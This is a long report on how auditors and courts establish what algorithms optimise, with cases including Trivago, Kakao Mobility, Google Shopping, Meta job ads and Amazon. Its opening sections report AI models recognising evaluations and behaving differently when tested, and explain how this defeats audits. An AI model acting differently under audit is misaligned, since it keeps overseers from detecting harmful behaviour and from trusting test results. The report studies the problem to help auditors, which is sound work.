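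The gap between the evaluation and real cases probably arose because many models misjudged what the evaluation was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, performance didn't change significantly. Performance rose substantially when models were told the right purpose and fell substantially when they were told the wrong one. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the evaluation matched the real cases only approximately.

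A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Looking inside the model can help. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal analysis linked test recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, both of which an auditor would need to correct the test results.

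### What "not rejected" means if the system recognizes the test

An audit can lose much of its power if the system detects that it is being tested. Suppose again that a hypothetical audit of whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers collects 1,100 independent answers while a brand's campaign is on and 1,100 while it is off. Suppose also that the campaign raises the rate at which ChatGPT recommends the brand from 20% to 25%, but has no effect whenever the model detects the audit.

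| Share of audit answers in which the model recognizes the test | Expected rate with the campaign on | Probability of detecting the influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 80% |
| Half | 22.5% | 30% |
| All | 20% | 5% |

If the model detects half the tests, the auditor can restore statistical power to 80% by collecting about 4,200 answers in each condition. If it detects all of them, more answers won't help, and power stays at 5%, the false alarm rate. An equivalence test would then clear ChatGPT as often as it would if advertising had no influence.

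An operator that manipulates an audit normally does so to pass, so a rejection is still credible. The rejection's credibility is less certain when a language model recognizes the test on its own. An auditor who saw only the evaluation results from OpenAI's six models would have overestimated how often they ignored warnings in real use.

Such tests may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the evaluation also tended to do better in real use. As in the car-wash example, a flawed measurement can still support a comparison. OpenAI also warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

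### How much access is enough?

More access could help auditors find out whether a system behaves differently in tests. Cen and Alur compare four kinds:

| Access to | What the auditor sees | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the system learned | Which of many possible models the developer trained on them |
| Training procedure | The type of model, the training objective and how the developer chose the final version | The effects of the data and the random starting weights |
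| Model skeleton | The parts of the system and how they connect, without the weights | How the system behaves with its actual weights |
| Trained model | Answers to queries and, with fuller access, the weights | The developer's reasoning and intentions |

Cen and Alur recommend black-box access to the trained model as the minimum, because only the trained model provides direct evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box access also reveals less of the company's technology, which matters because companies often invoke trade secrets to resist disclosure in court. But Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They contrast AI with human recruiters, who can hide their preferences from an auditor. A company can also hide how its system behaves by giving the auditor a different model,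 and recent language models sometimes behave differently in tests even without a substitution.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors two kinds of access beyond black-box access. White-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations lets them search for failures more effectively, interpret the model and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, data, deployment details and the company's own test results. Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective supports the paper's argument, since only the team limited to black-box access failed to find it.

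Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, disagrees in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She says an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that engineers can then find the cause. If the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter to her. She also sees a conflict of interest in paying the same people to find problems and fix them.

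O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. This has a great advantage over artificial queries, because the system can't have recognized a test that nobody was running at the time. However, the auditor depends on the company for complete records, unless a regulator or the users can supply them independently. Such records are also closer to what Casper and his co-authors call outside-the-box access than to queries, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

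Complete records of decisions may be enough for a discrimination complaint. They are less useful for telling rival objectives apart, which may require an intervention. Ideally, the intervention would affect a small random share of real traffic, so that neither the system nor its operator's staff could easily distinguish the test from ordinary use.

Reading the code can reveal a rule like Volkswagen's, because engineers wrote it into the software. If a language model learned during training to recognize tests, its code contains no such rule, because what it learned is spread across its weights. Similarly, a ranking system's code may show only that it sorts items by a predicted score, while the predictions depend on weights, recent data and settings stored elsewhere.

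Knowing the training objective isn't enough to predict how a system will behave either. In about 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an audit of this choice might have led the company to reconsider it. But an auditor couldn't have predicted from the weight alone which posts would rise. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. They could learn this only from how people used the site.

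Even an auditor with the full weights has to check that users get the same model. The auditor can compare the answers of their copy with those of the public service. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note in their two-source study that regulation does not currently support them. Either check applies only until the company next updates the model.

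## What do courts accept as evidence of how an algorithm makes its choices?

When an audit leads to a lawsuit, a court decides how much access the claimant gets and how much the evidence has to prove. Courts have long dealt with behaviour that could have either a lawful or an unlawful explanation, mostly in cases about secret agreements between competitors. Companies that have agreed on a price will charge the same amount, but companies that only watch each other's prices may also do so.

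### When the evidence also fits an innocent explanation

*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) concerned a discount herbicide distributor that lost its contract with Monsanto after other distributors complained about its prices. The US Supreme Court held that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to show an agreement to fix prices, because a manufacturer may listen to its distributors and then decide for itself. Spray-Rite needed evidence that tended to exclude the possibility that Monsanto had acted independently. It had such evidence, including testimony that Monsanto had threatened other discounters' supplies, and it won.

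In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the court applied the same rule at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether the evidence would allow a reasonable jury to find for the claimant. American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for twenty years to drive them out of business with low prices. But competition also normally lowers prices, and the alleged conspiracy would have required the Japanese companies to accept years of losses with little prospect of recovering them. The court held that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy does not, on its own, support an inference of conspiracy.

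*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned an earlier stage, before claimants can demand the defendant's documents. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories, relying mainly on the fact that none had entered another's. The Supreme Court held that even at this stage, claimants must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, though they need not show that it is probable. Facts "merely consistent with" an agreement are not enough. Two years later, the court confirmed that this standard applies to all federal civil cases.

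The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter test in its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993. The European Commission had inferred collusion partly from producers announcing similar prices at similar times. The court held that parallel behaviour proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation. Experts appointed by the court found that buyers wanted advance price announcements and that the market's structure could explain the similar prices, so the court annulled most of the Commission's findings. The test applies to cases that rest on parallel behaviour alone. Documents that record contacts between the companies can prove collusion more directly.

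| Stage | What the claimant or regulator must do about innocent explanations |
|---|---|
| US complaint | Allege facts that make an unlawful agreement plausible |
| US summary judgment | Produce evidence that makes independent action less likely, so that a reasonable jury could find an agreement |
| US civil trial | Persuade the jury that an agreement is more likely than not |
| EU decision based only on parallel behaviour | Show that no other explanation is plausible |

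In an audit, the innocent explanations would be the lawful candidate objectives that still fit the evidence. The claimant doesn't have to narrow the candidates to one. Suppose a booking site moves a hotel up the page when its fee rises, and the evidence can't distinguish "relevance times fee" from "relevance plus 0.2 times fee". If the law forbids any influence of fees, the claimant can win without knowing which is right. But if the higher fee also paid for faster customer service, which users value, the site might be ranking hotels on service rather than fees, and that lawful explanation would fit the evidence too.

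### Two experts on Trivago's algorithm

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia considered a dispute over how an algorithm made its choices. Trivago's website compares the prices that different booking sites charge for the same hotel. For each hotel, it displayed one "top position" offer in large green type, with others in smaller type beside it. Each booking site chose how much to bid per click and paid Trivago when someone clicked on its offer. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleged that Trivago had led consumers to believe that the top offer was the cheapest or was better in some other way, when Trivago chose it mainly for the payment.

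The algorithm scored each offer and put the highest-scoring one in the top position. Each side called a computer scientist, and both analysed Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. Mr Bajanov, for the ACCC, first studied what affected the score and found that price mattered most. He then argued that this was the wrong question, since many offers never had a realistic chance of winning. He trained a gradient boosting model, a standard machine-learning method, to predict which offer would win. In this model, the payment accounted for 52.9% to 59.2% of the importance, depending on the date, and price for only about 1%.

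Professor Parkes, Trivago's expert, varied the inputs to the actual algorithm to see how the winner changed. He attributed 45.5% to 60.0% of the importance to price and 33.8% to 44.8% to the payment. He thought booking sites had to match one another's prices to have any chance of the top position, and the payment then broke ties. He compared this to a neighbourhood where all the flats cost about the same. Natural light might seem to explain which flats people rent, but only because nobody would consider an overpriced one.

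An invented example shows how both experts could be right. Suppose the score is five times the payment minus the price.

| Offer | Price | Payment per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $0.50 | −197.50 |
| B | $202 | $1.60 | −194.00 |
| C | $200 | $1.00 | −195.00 |

Offer B wins although it is the most expensive, and the scores follow the same order as the payments. A model trained to predict winners from many such listings would attribute nearly all of the result to the payment. But B would fall to last place if it raised its price by 10%, and would stay first if it cut its payment by 10%. The predictive model measures what explains the differences in results among the offers that sites actually made, while varying the inputs measures how the results would change if those offers changed.

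The experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question, and Justice Moshinsky saw no need to choose between the methods. He noted that the payment was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures. Both analyses are therefore evidence against a candidate objective in which payment has no influence, although they give different estimates of how much it has.

### What the evidence said about Trivago's claim

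The most useful figure for the ACCC, which the experts agreed on, was that the top offer was more expensive than at least one other offer for the same hotel in 66.8% of listings. The top offer was within 1% of the cheapest price in 63.1% of listings, but more than 10% above it in about 11%. The judge doubted that "tie-breaker" was an apt description where the difference was substantial. When the top offer was not the cheapest, it came with a higher payment than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

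The data behind the 66.8% figure included offers that Trivago had left out because the booking site bid too little, and some of these were presumably the cheapest. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the algorithm's choice among the offers on the page. An auditor studying how the scoring worked would have to separate it from the exclusion of low bidders, but the distinction made no difference to a consumer who believed that the top offer was the cheapest.

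Trivago could still have defended the claim by showing that its more expensive top offers were better in some other way. Parkes collected 85 listings in which the top offer was at least 1% more expensive than the cheapest one displayed, and compared the two offers on features such as free cancellation, breakfast and Wi-Fi. The offers differed in 87% of cases, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer. The algorithm did not use these features, so Parkes inferred that the payments carried information about them. A booking site with a more attractive offer could expect more clicks to become bookings, and so could bid more per click.

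Justice Moshinsky declined to draw that inference because neither expert had seen how booking sites set their bids. Parkes also hadn't estimated what the extra features were worth, and his comparison left out the offers that Trivago didn't display. These are good reasons, because the pattern fits Parkes's explanation but could also arise if large booking sites bid more and offer free cancellation for unrelated reasons. Even if payments tend to rise with quality, a more expensive top offer wouldn't always be better than every alternative.

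The judge was equally cautious about the landing page score, which heavily influenced the factor by which the algorithm adjusted each payment. Trivago described the score in its documents as a measure of how good the booking site's page was for users, but it called no employee to confirm this, and neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated the score. The judge would not assume from the name and description that the score measured quality. He added that a well-designed booking page would in any case reveal little about the hotel offer itself.

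The judge found that Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago had already admitted that part of its advertising wrongly suggested the site would quickly and easily find the cheapest rates. The judge considered it enough, to show that this claim was misleading, that Trivago hid some offers because the booking site's bid was too low.

### The appeal and the penalty

In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia upheld the decision against Trivago. Trivago argued that the ACCC had alleged that the algorithm selected offers "primarily" by payment, while the experts agreed that price had the larger effect on the score. The judges replied that the ACCC had also alleged, and proved, that the algorithm gave payment significant weight. To show that Trivago's claim to consumers was false, the ACCC didn't need to prove that payment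 was the main factor.

Trivago also called Bajanov's predictive model irrelevant because it used only the algorithm's results and not its code. The judges found that Trivago had given no convincing reason why a court couldn't infer how an algorithm works from its outputs. The finding is encouraging for outside auditors, but the inference had unusually strong support here. Parkes, who had access to the real algorithm, agreed that a difference in payment best explained why a more expensive offer beat the cheapest one.

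The ACCC bore the burden of proof throughout, but the judges remarked that Trivago knew best how its algorithm worked and had chosen not to call any of its staff as witnesses. A company doesn't have to explain its algorithm, but a court may not believe an innocent explanation without evidence from the people who know how it works.

In Australian law, circumstantial evidence must do more than leave a court guessing between equally probable inferences (*Luxton v Vines*, 1952). Trivago relied on this rule to challenge the trial judge's inference that the higher comparison price it showed in red above its top offer was sometimes for a different type of room. The appeal judges did not consider the inference a guess, because Trivago's pop-up text warned that the room type might differ, and Trivago had admitted the same problem with an earlier version of the display.

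In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky ordered Trivago to pay penalties of A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. By then the court had better evidence of how many people the practice had affected. Of about 104 million clicks on top offers, about 57 million were on an offer that wasn't the cheapest for that hotel. The judge also barred Trivago for five years from making the false claim about its top offers, but did not order it to stop using payments to choose them.

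### Taxi dispatch in South Korea

A regulator that objects to an algorithm's choices themselves may need stronger evidence about the algorithm. In 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) fined Kakao Mobility, whose app dominates taxi-hailing in South Korea, 27.1 billion won (about $20 million). According to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), the KFTC found that the app gave priority to taxis affiliated with Kakao's franchise, Kakao T Blue, and sent less profitable rides of under a kilometre to other drivers.

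The dispute centred on Kakao's use of drivers' acceptance rates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*. The KFTC believed that Kakao had designed its dispatch method to favour affiliated drivers. Kakao said it had started using acceptance rates to reduce taxi shortages, before it had any affiliated taxis. On 22 May 2025 the Seoul High Court annulled the KFTC's order and fine, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. The court apparently accepted Kakao's explanation. According to Chambers' summary, it found it difficult to conclude that Kakao had discriminated.

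If affiliated drivers accept more calls, "favours affiliated drivers" and "favours drivers who are likely to accept" both predict that they will receive more calls. To separate the two, an auditor could compare an affiliated and an independent driver who are equally far from the passenger and have the same acceptance rate. A dispatcher that cared only about acceptance and distance would have no reason to prefer either. The auditor could also follow drivers who joined the franchise and see whether their calls increased before their acceptance rates did. (Even a dispatcher that passed both tests might use a measure of acceptance that its designers had chosen because it helped affiliated drivers. The auditor would need internal documents to find that out.)

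The KFTC's dispatch statistics may also have covered too short a period. The news site OhmyNews (2026), in an article critical of Kakao, reports that this made insufficient proof an issue in court. *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling* (Lee, 2025) reports that the KFTC took the case to the Supreme Court. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

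Prosecutors had a similar difficulty with the dispatch allegations and dropped them in January 2026, saying they couldn't establish criminal liability. But they did indict the company and three executives on a separate charge, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kakao Mobility, key execs indicted for fair trade violations* (2026), alleging that Kakao cut off ordinary calls to more than 15,000 driver accounts linked to two rival franchises that had refused to sign partnership agreements. Prosecutors also say executives had considered the plan a year earlier and rejected it because it would probably break the law. Kakao denies intending to restrict competition.

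If the allegations in the blocking case are true, the affected drivers lost their calls when the rival franchises refused to sign, and a preference for drivers likely to accept wouldn't explain that. The case therefore doesn't depend on working out a subtle preference from thousands of dispatches. The discussions among executives would also be direct evidence of purpose, which dispatch data can't provide.

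Regulators can lose even when they object to a specific part of a ranking formula. In the Supreme Court of Korea's *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) had challenged a "boosting" component in a video search engine's relevance score and how the operator shared information about the algorithm. The court sent the part of the case that the operator had lost back to the Seoul High Court and dismissed the KFTC's appeal.

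### Will the court hear the expert?

Most claimants need an expert to explain what an audit found, and US judges screen that testimony before a jury hears it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

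The judge's role in screening expert testimony comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug caused birth defects. The Supreme Court suggested that judges consider factors including whether the method can be tested, its known or potential error rate, peer review, the standards for carrying it out and its acceptance among specialists. An audit with a decision rule fixed in advance, a known false positive rate and a positive control does well on most of these. An auditor who tried many comparisons and reported only the most striking one would have trouble stating an error rate.

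*Daubert* also requires the method to fit the question. In the court's example, an expert on the phases of the moon could help show whether a night was dark, but not whether a full moon had made someone behave irrationally. Bajanov's predictive model would fit the question of what distinguished the winning offers on three dates. If the ACCC had used it to show the effect of a booking site raising its price, a US judge could reasonably have excluded it.

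In Australia, the Evidence Act requires an expert's opinion to be based wholly or substantially on specialized knowledge from training, study or experience, and the expert normally has to explain how that knowledge leads to the opinion. In the Trivago case, Justice Moshinsky refused to admit as evidence parts of a report by the ACCC's expert on consumer behaviour, but let the ACCC use them as arguments.

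When a court admits evidence, it agrees only to consider it, and the other side can still attack it. Excluding evidence often decides the case, though, because a claimant with no other evidence of how the algorithm works will probably lose at summary judgment.

### Getting access to the evidence

The ACCC's expert could analyse Trivago's own data, but many claimants can't get comparable access. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, examines how companies and public bodies resist requests for such access in court. It describes a Catch-22 in which claimants can't justify access without evidence that only access would provide. The paper examines selected cases, which show how this can happen but can't establish how often it does.

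Two US courts reached opposite decisions on whether defendants could access the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence links a suspect to a crime. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused access, partly because the defendant's expert already understood the method from patents and articles. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted it. It noted that TrueAllele's developer, who had a financial interest in the program, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of its accuracy. The defence could also point to a code review of a similar program, FST, which had uncovered an undocumented choice to discard some genetic data.

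*Pickett* seems the better decision. Different programs can implement the same published method, so understanding the method doesn't show what a particular program does. But the defence was lucky that someone had already inspected the code of a comparable system. A claimant who is the first to question a type of system won't have such an example.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score from a secret formula when sentencing a defendant. The court reasoned that the defendant could check his own answers and his score, but it required future reports to include a warning to judges about the formula's limitations. Cen and colleagues point out that a person who sees only his own inputs and score can't tell whether the result came from his own circumstances or from features of a group.

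A party can also have access but lack the resources to use it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's representatives search its training data on two virtual machines. After they had spent over 150 hours searching, some of their stored results disappeared, and the two sides disagreed about who was to blame. Cen and colleagues therefore count expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure as forms of access, along with models, data, documentation and usage logs.

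They argue that one form of access can often replace another. A company that wants to protect its source code might allow supervised tests or provide a representative sample of its logs. Under their proposed test, a court would first compare what the two sides can see. It would reject the request for access if the claimant could already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has. The court would then check whether the requested access offers at least as much benefit for its risk as the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm.

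The first step favours narrow claims. Even someone with a ranker's full weights might be unable to prove that it maximizes revenue and nothing else, but could easily show that payments affect its rankings. The second step may be harder to apply, because the court would have to put a money value on the risk of disclosure. Most of the information for that estimate would come from the company resisting disclosure.

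### When does a court need to know the objective?

How much a court needs to know about an algorithm's objective depends on what the claimant accuses the company of.

| Accusation | What the claimant must usually prove | Does the objective matter? |
|---|---|---|
| It misled customers | What its statement conveyed, and that this was untrue | Only if the statement was about the objective |
| It broke a promise about how it makes decisions | That it used a different process | Usually not |
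| Its system disadvantages a protected group | An unequal effect, which the company may then have to justify | It may matter to the justification |
| It unfairly favours its own services | Different treatment that a legitimate aim doesn't explain | Often, because a legitimate objective can be a defence |
| It intended to discriminate or exclude rivals | The purpose of the people responsible | It can support the case, but documents and witnesses are usually better evidence |

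A company's promise about how it makes decisions can be much easier to test than its algorithm's objective. Cen and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over a program called nH Predict, which patients say overruled doctors and led the insurer to deny them care. UnitedHealth replied that the program was only a guide. But the insurer's policies promised that physicians would make these decisions, and the court allowed the breach-of-contract claim to proceed. To win that claim, the patients would have to show who or what made the decisions, but not what nH Predict was optimizing.

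Cases about unequal effects can also begin without any finding about the algorithm's objective, as in a Dutch equality body's 2025 ruling on Facebook's job ads. The objective may come up later if the company argues that it had a legitimate aim and no fairer way to achieve it. Meta made this kind of argument when it said that it shows job ads to the people most likely to click. The court would then have to decide whether predicting clicks justifies the unequal effect.

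In self-preferencing cases like Kakao's, the algorithm's objective is often disputed from the start, because the same pattern may be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. A regulator that can't exclude the company's explanation may do better to look for a clear rule, such as a block on rivals' drivers, or a false public statement by the company.

Vague statements are harder to challenge. US courts generally treat boasts such as "the best travel site" as puffery, which no reasonable customer would take as a statement of fact. A booking site that says it offers "the most relevant results" might use this defence, but the defence would be much harder to make for a statement that hotels can't pay for a better position.

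## What do regulators require before they act on an audit?

A regulator can often demand a company's documents directly, while a claimant in a lawsuit usually needs a judge's help to get them. This power makes it easier for the regulator to investigate an algorithm, but it still has to show whatever the law requires. The table compares five regimes.

| Regime | What must be shown | Who must show it | What the operator can answer |
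|---|---|---|---|
| EU equality law | A neutral practice puts one sex, for example, at a disadvantage | The complainant establishes a presumption, then the operator must rebut it | The evidence is wrong, or the practice is a necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| EU competition law | A dominant company departed from normal competition in a way that could harm it | The European Commission | The conduct had a good reason, or benefits that outweigh the harm |
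| US monopolization law | A company with monopoly power excluded rivals by improper means | The FTC | The conduct improved the product |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A very large platform ranked its own services above similar ones | The Commission makes the finding, but the platform must demonstrate compliance | The services aren't separate or similar, or the platform treated them equally |
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform broke a specific duty, such as explaining how it ranks content | The Commission or a national authority, with yearly audits at the platform's expense | The platform did what the duty requires |

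None of the five requires anyone to identify the algorithm's objective. They differ mainly in what happens when a lawful objective, such as relevance, could explain the same behaviour.

### When a skewed audience is enough

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not the organization intended it to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites a case about Spanish pension rules that treated part-time workers less favourably. The EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination because more than 80% of part-time workers were women. An organization can justify such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

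The complainant has to establish only facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the burden of proof then shifts to the other side. This rule is particularly useful against opaque systems, and the Court of Justice applied it to one in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish employer paid individual supplements, and workers couldn't tell how it calculated them. Their union showed that men earned nearly 7% more on average than women in the same pay grades. The court held that when a pay system is completely opaque, a difference between men's and women's average pay across a fairly large number of workers is enough to make the employer prove that the system does not discriminate.

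In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that the employer's complete refusal to provide information could help establish the presumption.

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's job ads in several countries in 2022 and 2023. It used real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with gender-neutral wording and pictures, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann. Global Witness targeted only adults who lived in a given country or had recently been there, and let Facebook choose which of them saw the ads, according to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*.

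Across the countries tested, men made up 90.9% of the audience of ads for stereotypically male jobs, and women made up 78.6% of the audience of ads for stereotypically female ones, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The audience was 97% women for receptionist ads and 96% men for mechanic ads, two of the most extreme results, which the complainants' lawyers cite in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*.

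The sex ratio of Facebook's users can't explain these results, because the ads for the two kinds of job were skewed in opposite directions. But unlike the paired-ad studies of similar jobs at different employers, this test did not control for qualifications, and women may also have been less likely to click on the mechanic ads. A researcher could not rule out either explanation. Under equality law, Meta had to show that one of them was true and excused the skew.

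On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted that the tests had established a presumption of indirect discrimination and found that Meta had not refuted it, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules*. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* quotes the Institute as saying that Meta had acknowledged that gender could be among the data its algorithm used, and had not refuted that this could promote stereotypes. Meta had also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

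Global Witness hadn't targeted its job ads at either sex, and the skew appeared anyway. Meta's statement to journalists before the ruling, that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, therefore didn't address the complaint. According to NL Times, the Institute explained that the algorithm learns from what users click on and can form a one-sided picture of them. The Institute therefore found discrimination even though it accepted that Facebook was predicting clicks.

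The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and correct it, and that Meta hadn't shown it had done so. A company that never measures the skew in its ads will struggle to rebut a presumption of discrimination. Under New York's Local Law 144, by contrast, employers may benefit from supplying less data.

A skew in who sees an ad does not automatically lead to a finding of discrimination. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that the tests had also shown some ads reaching certain age groups more than others, but the Institute found no age discrimination.

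On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, similarly concluded that Meta's system indirectly discriminated based on sex and gave the company three months to report what it would do, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

These rulings are easier to obtain than to enforce. The Dutch ruling is not legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. In her interview, published in October 2026, Bannor called the ruling a precedent but mentioned no fine, court order or change to the algorithm.

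If the dispute reaches a court and Meta defends the skew as a result of predicting clicks, its own Variance Reduction System could make it hard to argue that the skew was necessary. But Meta could point to the system's cost and its weaker effect on job ads.

### What the Commission had to prove in Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in its search results. Google displayed that service in a box with pictures, usually at or near the top of the page. The ordinary search algorithms, which could demote rival comparison sites, did not apply to Google's service. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results.

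The Commission said it had analysed about 1.7 billion search queries. It also used traffic data, surveys and Google's internal documents, one of which included the line "Froogle simply doesn't work", about the company's first shopping service.

The Commission used click data to show that a result's position affects how often people click on it. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, and the first result on the second page about 1%. Moving the top result down to third place cut its clicks by about half, which shows that position itself matters. The click shares alone could not show this, because people could be clicking more on the first results just because Google puts the best ones there.

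The Commission also found that traffic to some rival sites fell suddenly after Google demoted them, by 85% in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany. Traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany since the conduct began.

Google argued that its shopping boxes had taken little traffic from rivals. The EU's General Court, which reviewed the decision in 2021, rejected an analysis that removed only the boxes, because Google had both promoted its own service and exposed its rivals to demotion. The right comparison was with a world in which Google had done neither.

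The court also held that the Commission did not have to prove actual harm to competition, because potential effects were enough. But it found that the Commission had not shown even potential effects in the market for general search engines. It annulled that part of the decision and left the fine unchanged.

Google also argued that it had designed its results to serve users. The General Court accepted that the ranking algorithms and the criteria for displaying the boxes might each be improvements, but held that this did not justify treating rivals differently. It also found that Google had not shown that the unequal treatment had benefits that outweighed the harm. Google could therefore have been trying to show relevant results and still have broken competition law. The Commission had said in 2017 that it did not object to the design of Google's search algorithms or to demotion as such.

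The Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024. It considered how much rivals depended on traffic from Google, how strongly users focused on the first results, and how hard the lost visitors would be to replace. It did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own service.

### Why the FTC closed its search inquiry

The FTC had examined similar conduct and closed its investigation in January 2013 by a unanimous vote. It asked whether Google had changed its results mainly to exclude competitors or to improve its product. It concluded that Google had mostly wanted to improve its search results and that any harm to rivals was incidental.

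The agency based this on documents, testimony and data, including the click figures that also came up in the dispute over Yelp's experiment. It called the evidence "largely consistent" with a benefit to consumers. It also did not want to second-guess a company's design decisions when they had plausible justifications backed by ample evidence.

This standard favours the operator much more than the one in Google Shopping does. If the evidence supports relevance as a purpose, the regulator has to show that relevance was a pretext or that the harm outweighed the benefit. Edelman and Lockwood's comparison of search engines could not show either, and neither could a more precise measurement of how often Google linked to its own services. Emails in which managers discussed keeping a rival off the page would have been more useful to the FTC than more searches.

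Both agencies could have been right about the same page, because a company can sincerely want to improve its results and still apply rules to rivals that it doesn't apply to itself. The FTC's reluctance to redesign products is reasonable, but it gives considerable protection to a company that has documented its quality improvements well, even if its ranking is biased.

### The FTC's case against Amazon

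The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it illegally maintained a monopoly. Their complaint accuses Amazon of biasing its search results towards its own products, but the case concentrates on other alleged conduct, such as punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, which the FTC says creates an artificial price floor across online retail.

The case also concerns an algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the FTC, Amazon used it to find products where it predicted that other online shops would follow its price increases, and so extracted more than a billion dollars from consumers. Amazon says that the FTC has mischaracterized the tool and that the company stopped using it years ago. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* reports Amazon's explanation that Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching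 from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels.

These are two candidate objectives, and they make different predictions. If Nessie only corrected prices that had fallen too far, its increases should follow sharp drops and stop once prices had recovered. If it looked for opportunities to raise prices, it should also have raised prices that were already normal, and more often where rivals tended to follow. The FTC could test this with Amazon's pricing records. (Both could be partly true, for example if engineers built the tool for the first purpose and managers later used it for the second.)

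Internal documents can help show which it was. In July 2026 the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal communications, and said the company needed to review its other claims of this kind (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon Ordered To Give FTC Docs It Claimed Were Privileged*).

The trial, which a judge will decide without a jury, has not begun. The judge refused to delay it from its then-scheduled start in late March 2027 (Koenig 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). A week later, in October 2026, Amazon asked for the Nessie claims to be dropped (Riley 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). On 4 December the two sides' economists appeared before the judge and disagreed about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*).

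California is pursuing a parallel case about the "featured offer", the one Amazon displays most prominently for a product. PYMNTS reports that a state court refused to decide the case early in Amazon's favour because the two sides still disagreed about whether Amazon's featured-offer policy promotes or suppresses competition. An audit could establish that sellers lose the featured offer when they charge less on another site, but the court would still need evidence of how this affects prices elsewhere.

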